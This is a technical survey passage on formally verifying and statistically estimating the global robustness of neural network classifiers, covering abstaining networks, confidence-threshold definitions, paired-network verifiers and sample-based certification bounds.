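For ε = 0.2 in ℓ2, the network in the running example has to certify each answer within radius 0.1. Since m has Lipschitz constant √2, the network answers only if m is above 0.141 or below −0.141. Along the sloping stretch of the boundary, it abstains in a strip exactly 0.2 wide. Along the straight stretches, where m changes more slowly, the strip is 0.283 wide, so the network abstains more often than it has to.

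An attacker can still force an abstention. The network answers A at (0.4, 0.4), where m = 0.2, but moving the input by 0.085 to (0.46, 0.46) reduces m to 0.08, and the network returns ⊥. To get the answer B, the attacker must move the input by more than 0.2.

The definition of global robustness does not require a Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues point out that a globally robust model is equivalent to an ordinary model with a routine that releases an answer only after certifying it at ε/2. A complete verifier could do the certifying, but each answer might then take minutes or hours.

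### Confidence thresholds

Classifiers usually report a confidence with each label. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a confident input should keep its label:

‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ implies f(x) = f(y).

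This form is called asymmetric because the confidence condition applies to x but not to y. It allows a decision boundary by exempting inputs with low confidence, but it still forbids a confident input from having a low-confidence neighbour with a different label.

In their 2026 paper on differential zonotopes, Athavale and colleagues argue that this is stricter than many systems need. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. A system that rejects answers below 80% would never act on the second answer. Their symmetric form therefore requires only that two confident inputs agree:

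‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ implies f(x) = f(y).

If a system replaces every answer at or below τ with ⊥, the symmetric form becomes the GloRo definition.

With two classes, a confidence above τ means a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 0.405 for τ = 0.6. In the running example, a step of ε in ℓ∞ changes m by at most 2ε, so a confident input keeps its label for ε up to about 0.2. Confident inputs from different classes have values of m at least 0.81 apart, so the symmetric form holds for ε up to about 0.4. The asymmetric form implies the symmetric form at the same ε and τ, but not the reverse.

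### Checking two inputs at once

An ordinary verifier searches for a single bad input, but it takes a pair of inputs to violate a global robustness property. The standard solution, self-composition, treats two copies of the network as one larger network. The verifier then constrains the two inputs to be within ε of each other and searches for a pair whose outputs violate the property.

Boetius and Leue show how to prove robustness for every pair of nearby inputs with existing verifiers by adding two small hand-built networks. The first takes an input and an offset of at most ε per coordinate, and produces the pair. The second turns the original network's outputs for that pair into a single number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the robustness requirement. The verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative.

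Copying the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of on and off combinations. If the original network has 15 ReLUs, the number of combinations rises from 32,768 to about a billion.

Bounding the two copies separately also discards the fact that their inputs are close. In the running example with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.6, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1 on the square where both input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so each copy's m lies between −1 and 1. These bounds alone allow the two values of m to differ by as much as 2, so they do not rule out a confident A in one copy and B in the other.

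The remedy is to carry a bound on the difference through the layers as well:

1. Each input coordinate differs by at most 0.1 between the copies.
2. ReLU never lengthens a difference, so each hidden neuron also differs by at most 0.1.
3. The output subtracts both neurons from 1, so the two values of m differ by at most 0.2.

If the first copy is confident in A, its m is above 0.405, so the second copy's m is above 0.205 and its label is A too. The same reasoning works for B, so the asymmetric property holds for every pair in the square.

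Plain intervals are often too loose for the differences as well. Athavale and colleagues use a small example network with the output ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, each neuron can differ by 0.2 between the copies, so interval arithmetic gives 0.4 for the output, but the true maximum is 0.2. If d1 and d2 are the input differences, the first neuron differs by d1 + d2 because it is always on, and the second differs by λ(d1 − d2) for some λ between 0 and 1. The sum is (1 + λ)d1 + (1 − λ)d2, which is at most 0.2 in size for any such λ. Keeping the differences as formulas lets parts of them cancel.

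TwoSafe, the tool from the 2026 paper, does this with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of points as a centre plus several adjustable terms, each controlled by a number between −1 and 1. For an input coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

The shared number a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them separately. The inputs differ by 0.05(b − c), which never exceeds 0.1, so this covers every pair of allowed inputs within 0.1 of each other and no other pairs. Simpler choices fail. If x and y share every term, they are always equal, and if they share none, they can differ by 1. Adding a separate term of size 0.1 to y alone lets y leave the allowed range.

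At the output, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different labels to check whether one copy can confidently predict the first label while the other predicts the second. If no program has a solution, the property holds. If the bounds are too loose to decide, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of a, b or c. Halving the range of a produces two overlapping parts, which together still include every pair. Cutting the input range at 0.5 for both copies would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut, such as 0.48 and 0.52.

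SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, also tracks the difference between the two copies at each neuron, but splits into two cases by its sign. One case assumes that the neuron's input is larger in the first copy, and the other that it is larger in the second. ReLU preserves the order of two numbers, so each case gives a tighter bound on the difference after the ReLU. These splits don't determine whether each ReLU is on or off, so the method is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true property however long it runs.

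### What the tools have proved

The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues runs the complete verifier Marabou on two copies of the network. They tested small networks that predict credit risk, income, reoffending and success in the bar exam, at confidence thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. For credit risk, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. It verified the other three networks for confidence above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less.

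Marabou cannot represent softmax exactly, so the method approximates it, with an error that grows with the number of classes. With two classes the error is negligible. With three it is about 0.17, so certifying a threshold of 0.9 requires a proof at 0.73. The paper's formula gives an error of 0.33 with five classes. Because the method requires a confidence above 0.5 in the approximate network, it could not certify any threshold below about 0.83 with five classes.

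According to the 2026 paper, this earlier work covered networks with at most 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues tried TwoSafe on networks with up to 500 ReLUs, allowing two hours per proof. The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each form, with the time in brackets. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
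| Bar exam success | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (1 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (3 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

TwoSafe proved the asymmetric form for 12 of 20 combinations of network, distance and threshold, and the symmetric form for 15. It also found one genuine counterexample to the symmetric form. The older method proved two of the 20, both on the bar exam network. On the rest, it ran out of time or memory or reported counterexamples that were mostly spurious.

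The activity-recognition network uses data from wearable sensors to predict whether someone is walking, standing or doing another activity. Its proofs cover every combination of its 561 sensor values, but only for tiny changes. Each input runs from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of its range. The researchers trained this network with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier. For collision avoidance, the proof covers only a box within the input space, and proving the symmetric form there took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits.

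Fukuda and colleagues tested the bounded-change property on 817 problems, using networks with between 305 and 9,518 neurons. An existing method that tracks difference bounds without splitting settled 115 of them. Of the rest, SABRE settled 204, and the better of two methods that split individual ReLUs settled 98. Together, SABRE and the existing method settled 39% of the problems, ranging from 21% for CIFAR-10 to 54% for the smaller of two digit networks.

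Although the image problems are called global, each one covers only pairs within 3/256 of each other inside a ball around a single image. The largest of these balls has an ℓ∞ radius of 12/256, or about 0.047, and most unseen photographs lie far outside such a ball. Only the collision-avoidance problems cover larger regions of ordinary operation.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, searches for the margin threshold t. It encodes two copies of the network in an optimisation problem to find the input with the largest margin that some allowed change can still push into another class. Each such input it finds shows that t must be higher than that input's margin. Meanwhile, the solver proves an upper limit on t, which is a valid threshold even if time runs out before the lower and upper limits meet.

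VHAGaR reduces computation by identifying neurons that must have the same value in both copies of the network. If the allowed change blackens a small square, these include every neuron that depends only on pixels outside the square. VHAGaR also starts from a large set of inputs with different margins and adjusts them together, looking for inputs that the network classifies confidently but that still change class when perturbed.

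The tests used image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons and had a time limit of three hours. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds on t was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. These gaps are in units of score, so whether 1.9 is small depends on the margins a network usually produces.

In one test, the allowed change blackened a 3 by 3 square at the centre of a digit image. VHAGaR found the exact threshold for when this could cause a 2 to be classified as a 3. Estimates based on sampled inputs were about a third of that threshold, so an engineer who relied on them would have trusted inputs whose classification the change could flip.

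### A rule to apply after one forward pass

Once such a proof exists, a user can apply it to an untested input y by running the network just once and comparing the resulting margin or confidence with the proven threshold.

| Property proved for distance ε | Check at y | What follows for every input within ε of y |
|---|---|---|
| Each score changes by at most δ | Margin above 2δ | Same label |
| Margin threshold t for y's class | Margin at least t | Same label |
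| GloRo, certified at ε/2 | Answer is not ⊥ | Same label or ⊥ |
| Asymmetric confidence | Confidence above τ | Same label |
| Symmetric confidence | Confidence above τ | Same label or low confidence |

The rule applies only if y lies in the region the proof covers, and only to changes that keep y in that region.

Where the last column reads "same label", y has an ordinary certificate of radius ε, even if no tested input is near it. This guarantee also protects a user who receives an input that someone has already altered. If the altered input y passes and the original is within ε of it, the original has the same label. Under the symmetric form, the original could have a different label with low confidence, in which case the system would reject the original but accept the altered copy.

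Most of these rules give every qualifying input the same radius, however large its margin. A stored Lipschitz constant gives a radius that grows with the margin. The bounded-change property can also give larger radii for larger margins in a convex region, such as a box. Moving a distance of 4ε takes four steps of ε, and each step changes a score by at most δ. Each score therefore changes by at most 4δ, and the gap between two scores by at most 8δ, so an input with a margin above 8δ keeps its label up to 4ε away within the region.

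### How many inputs the exceptions remove

A useless network can satisfy all these definitions. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that always answers ⊥ meets theirs. They discourage this in training by never treating ⊥ as the correct answer, which penalizes the network whenever it abstains. On MNIST, their network gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. It abstained or answered incorrectly on the other 37%.

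Newer Lipschitz networks would abstain on fewer images at small radii. If LipNeXt abstained on every CIFAR-10 image that it could not certify at 36/255, it would be globally robust at 72/255 and still answer 81.7% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet at radius 1, it would answer only 22.4% correctly under the same policy.

The loss is harder to see with confidence thresholds. A network that never reaches the threshold satisfies both forms at any distance. Athavale and colleagues reply that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated and undesirable. Even if they are right, the proof doesn't show whether a network has this problem.

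For example, they write that the credit-risk network is robust for all input distances when its confidence is at least 0.75. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels. If some input had a confidence above 0.75, an input with the other label would lie at some distance from it and contradict the claim. Taken literally, the claim therefore means that no input has a confidence that high, which makes the guarantee empty. But they tested distances only up to 1.0, so a confident input could still exist if the input region is wider than that.

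A threshold of exactly 0.5 raises a similar doubt for two-class networks, because their confidence is that low only when the two classes tie. By the stepping argument, a proof at that threshold over a connected region would normally mean that the network gives every input in the region the same label.

TwoSafe partially checks whether a guarantee is vacuous by running the network at the centres of its zonotopes to see if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold at any of them. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs this way for every network except collision avoidance, where the proofs could be vacuous. One confident input is enough to show that a guarantee isn't vacuous, but a user also needs to know what share of real inputs exceed the threshold.

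Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the labels. On the square from −1 to 1, the running example's confidence never exceeds 0.731, so it passes at τ = 0.75 for every ε. Multiplying all its scores by 10 leaves every label and exact radius unchanged, but (0.44, 0.44) now has a confidence of 0.77 in class A, while (0.54, 0.54) belongs to class B, so the rescaled network fails at ε = 0.1. A threshold such as 0.9 therefore means little without the share of correctly classified test inputs above it.

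Requiring robustness for every possible input can make the exceptions larger than necessary. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and a single noisy image with a large margin can raise the threshold for every real photograph. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that their definition could in principle be limited to meaningful inputs, but that there is generally no formal description of them. Boetius and Leue see an advantage in the ⊥ class, because it lets a network abstain on noise and still answer on real images.

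Whether abstention is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected input. A person can review a rejected medical scan, but a collision-avoidance system has to give some advice in time. Users may also need the most help with inputs near the boundary, and an attacker can push other inputs toward it to overload the reviewers.

As with ordinary certificates, passing the threshold does not make an answer correct. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable and useful signal from current certification is a missing certificate. On that view, the abstentions are the valuable part of a GloRo Net. But a network may also abstain because its Lipschitz bound is loose, so an abstention is a reason to examine the input but doesn't show that anyone has tampered with it.

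## Estimating robustness at untested inputs from a tested sample

Researchers still cannot prove robustness for every pair of nearby inputs on most large networks that were not designed for such proofs. Instead, they usually certify a sample of test images and report the share that pass. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, this helps designers compare networks but guarantees nothing about the balls around unchecked inputs. The share does support a weaker claim, an estimate of how often new inputs would pass.

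### The share of future inputs that would pass

Fix a network, a radius, a verifier and a time limit. Let p be the probability that a fresh input from some source would be both correctly classified and certified if somebody checked it. The certified accuracy p̂ of a sample of n inputs estimates p. If the inputs are independent draws from that source, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

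Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = 1.358/√n, the margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Inputs checked | Margin of error | Upper limit on the failure rate if every input passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

The last column uses a sharper argument. If a share q of inputs would fail, all n tested inputs pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n.

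The CIFAR-10 network in the first section had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images, so p is between 64.7% and 67.4% with 95% confidence. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. Timeouts count as failures, so the share of inputs where the network is actually robust may be higher.

The bound assumes independent inputs. Ten thousand video frames from ten car journeys may carry little more information than ten independent images. The bound also assumes the engineer chose the network before looking at the sample. An engineer who certifies ten networks on the same 100 images and keeps the best needs a margin that holds for all ten at once, which is 17.3 percentage points instead of 13.6.

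### Particular neighbours and chosen inputs

The estimate does not show whether a particular neighbour would pass. Suppose the inputs in the running example are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, and the network is robust at 86% of them for a radius of 0.1 in ℓ∞. The point (0.35, 0.35) passes because its exact radius is 0.15, but its neighbour (0.45, 0.45), at distance 0.1, fails because its exact radius is 0.05. The 86% is an average over the square, so someone with a specific input must check it to find out whether it passes.

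The estimate applies to an attacker who receives a random input and can alter it by at most the certified radius. Such an attacker fails on at least a share p of inputs. But an attacker who can choose the starting input will choose one that does not pass. Even if 95% of inputs pass, a random batch of 100 contains at least one that does not with probability 99.4%. Cullen and colleagues warn that access to the certificates helps an attacker who can choose, because the certificates show where adversarial examples cannot be.

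### Do radii on new images look the same?

Certified accuracy at one radius can also be a poor guide to a network's robustness at other radii. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues compared two digit classifiers on training images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012, one was robust at 100% of the images it classified correctly and the other at 93%. At 0.04 the order reversed, with the first robust at 49% and the second at 66%. The paper therefore proposes estimating the exact robustness radius at every sampled input and reporting the whole distribution.

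If exact radii are computed for 100 sampled inputs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimated share of inputs above each radius is within 13.6 percentage points of the true share, for all radii at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single radius.

Bosman and colleagues estimated these distributions for 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They excluded the images each network misclassified, leaving 1,147 training cases and 1,154 test cases in total. For each case, a complete verifier searched for the exact radius on a grid with steps of 0.002. Timeouts or other errors loosened the result in only 61 cases.

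The study found no statistically significant difference between training and test radii for any of the 12 networks, and concludes that the training images are enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. However, with about 96 images in each group, the test detects a difference only if the two distributions are about 20 percentage points apart at some radius. Leaving out misclassified images also hides any difference in accuracy between training and test data.

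For 11 of the networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a normal curve. If that were exactly right, an engineer could calculate what fraction of new inputs have a radius below any given value. But a sample this small can't confirm the shape of the lower tail, where the most fragile inputs are. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not follow a log-normal distribution.

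The radius at an image also depends on the network. Across pairs of the 12 networks, the rank correlation between the two networks' radii on the same images averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. One network may therefore be robust at an image where another with similar accuracy is fragile.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured how much certified robustness varies when only the random seed changes between training runs. The researchers trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on Mars photographs, where the task is to detect frost. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, allowing up to five minutes per query.

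They then split the 100 images into two halves of 50 and calculated the correlation, across the ten networks, between the number of images certified in one half and the number certified in the other. The table shows all three MNIST radii and three of the six Mars radii.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across networks | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
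| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

The standard deviation in accuracy among the MNIST networks was only 0.057 points, so accuracy was almost no help in identifying which networks were robust. An estimate of certified accuracy therefore applies to one trained network, and a retrained network needs a new sample.

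The low Mars correlations do not adequately support the paper's conclusion that certified robustness may not generalise well to new test sets. The correlation measures whether the networks that do best on one half also do best on the other, and networks of similar robustness can easily swap places by chance. When 62% of inputs pass, the share in a random sample of 50 has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. That is more than the spread among the Mars networks at radius 0.0006, although some of this sampling variation affects all ten networks equally because they were tested on the same images. The MNIST networks differed by far more than chance would explain, so their ranking was stable.

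Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. A low correlation is consistent with Hoeffding's bound, which concerns one fixed network, but it means that an engineer who picks the best of several seeds should measure that network again on fresh images.

### Certificates far from the training data

All these estimates assume that new inputs come from the same source as the sample. A certificate at a new input is not evidence of this, because ReLU networks are also robust at inputs far enough from the training data, as Franco, Lorenz and colleagues prove in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*.

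A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each one. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Every score changes at a constant rate from then on. The class whose score grows fastest eventually has the highest score, and its margin over the other classes grows linearly with α. The margin eventually becomes large enough to certify a ball around αx, provided that the ball fits inside the region and no two classes have identical slopes there.

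In the running example, the point (100, 100) belongs to class B and has an exact ℓ∞ radius of 99.5. This would be true even if every training input had been between −1 and 1.

Pixel values are bounded, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's setting is unlikely in practice for images. They therefore also tested whether certified radii could separate familiar images from real images of other things. They scored each network by the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a random familiar image has a larger certified radius than a random unfamiliar one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

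Digit classifiers scored between 78% and 94% when the unfamiliar images were letters, Japanese characters and clothing. Three traffic-sign networks scored between 55% and 72% against everyday objects and house numbers. A fourth, trained with extra images of other things to help it recognise unfamiliar inputs, scored only 19% to 34%. On that network, the verifier certified unfamiliar images more readily than traffic signs, although standard detectors for unfamiliar inputs scored above 97%.

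On familiar images, certificates were more informative about whether the label was correct. In one traffic-sign example, requiring a small certified radius reduced correct answers from about 90% of the test images to 80%, and wrong answers from about 8% to 2%. About one in 40 of the remaining answers was wrong, compared with one in 12 before.

This advantage shrank when the images changed. After random rescaling of the signs, one network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 38.6%. Its score for separating correct answers from wrong ones by certified radius fell from 87.7% to 54.4%, so a certificate was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct.

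### Rejecting inputs with a small radius

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes using certified radii to screen inputs as they arrive. The system runs an incomplete verifier on each input and rejects the input if its certified radius is below a threshold. On an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of misclassified images and only 3% of correctly classified ones. It also rejected at least 95% of the adversarial examples from each attack tested. These rejection rates come from the first 100 images of each kind, and random samples of 100 gave similar results.

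At these rates, the system would misclassify 138 of 10,000 ordinary digit images and reject about 104 of those. The error rate would fall from 1.4% among all images to about 0.4% among accepted ones. The system would also reject about 296 correctly classified images, so roughly three in four rejections of ordinary images would be unnecessary.

The results of Liu and colleagues and those of Franco and colleagues are compatible because Liu and colleagues considered only inputs that belong to one of the network's classes. They did not show a digit classifier a letter or a shirt, the kind of input for which a large radius can be most misleading.

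The adversarial examples were also relatively easy to detect. Two of the attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their examples lie just across the decision boundary, where the radius has to be small. An attacker who moves further can get a larger radius. In the running example, moving from the origin to (0.51, 0.51) gives an input in class B with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, while moving to (0.8, 0.8) gives one with a radius of 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, adversarial examples from a simpler attack had the same average certified radius as correctly classified images, 0.0017.

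Liu and colleagues recognise that attackers who know the threshold could look for adversarial examples with large radii, but believe that these are hard to find on an accurate network. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates, but point out that this is a heuristic with no theory behind it.

### Global robustness scores from samples

Some methods use a sample to estimate robustness across a whole class or data source. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) computes, for each class, the probability that a random small change to a random image of that class moves the network's confidence in the class by less than a chosen amount.

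Their tool draws images of the class and discards those that the network misclassifies. It estimates a local score for each remaining image using the method from *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), which samples random changes and fits a normal curve to the network's confidence in wrong labels, and then averages the scores. On a CIFAR-10 network, with 100 images per class, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.04 and an allowed confidence change of 0.07, the class averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

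These scores measure resistance to random changes, not to attacks. In the running example, randomly changing each coordinate of (0.45, 0.45) by up to 0.1 crosses the boundary only 12.5% of the time, but an attacker who chooses the changes can cross it every time.

The stated error also depends on a strong assumption, that all local scores lie within five standard deviations of the average. Levy and colleagues justify it with a test for normality and use it to supply the known range that Hoeffding's inequality requires. They report that the probability of a 5-point error is less than 0.16% for every class. Local scores are probabilities, so without the assumption their known range is 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the inequality's upper limit on the same probability is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A few very fragile images that the sample missed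 could violate the assumption.

The sample must also represent the class. For aeroplanes, the researchers used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, so the highest score in the experiment applies to only one type of aircraft.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws its inputs from a program that generates them. It estimates the risk of failure directly for some of these inputs and fits a linear model that predicts the risk for the others from their margins. Its result therefore depends on how realistic the generated inputs are and how well the linear model fits.

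### A lower limit on the radius from confidence

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) avoids several of these assumptions. Its method records the network's confidence at each sampled input and the radius found by a local robustness check. For a new input, it looks up the smallest radius recorded among sampled inputs where the network's confidence was at least as high.

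With 989,534 independent samples, a tester can be 99% sure that fewer than 1% of fresh inputs at or above a given confidence have a smaller radius than the table lists. This holds for every confidence level that, according to the sample, at least 1% of inputs reach. Raising both 1% figures to 5% gives a weaker guarantee, which needs 31,635 samples. The number of pixels doesn't matter, because the argument uses only each input's confidence and radius.

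Most of the larger sample is needed to cover all confidence levels and radii at once. The proof has to show that confident but fragile inputs make up less than 0.01% of the source. About 46,000 samples without a counterexample would be enough to show this for one confidence level and one radius chosen in advance.

The guarantee is only as strong as the check run on each sampled input. For the larger samples, Blohm and colleagues used an adversarial attack, which can miss closer counterexamples. Their result therefore predicts how new inputs would fare against that attack, not whether they are robust. A sound verifier does certify the radii, but checking 31,635 images with one took about four hours on a network with 1.7 million parameters.

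The researchers tested the method in 230 runs on 40 networks, and the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211. They suspect that many of the 19 violations arose because the samples, which they made by adding random noise to validation images, were not true draws from the data source.

They also prove how such a mismatch weakens the guarantee. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. For the larger sample, the limit of 1% becomes

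(0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ).

If Λ is 0.001, the limit rises to 12%. If Λ is 0.005, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. A change of camera or lighting, or an attacker who chooses the inputs, could easily cause a larger mismatch than that.
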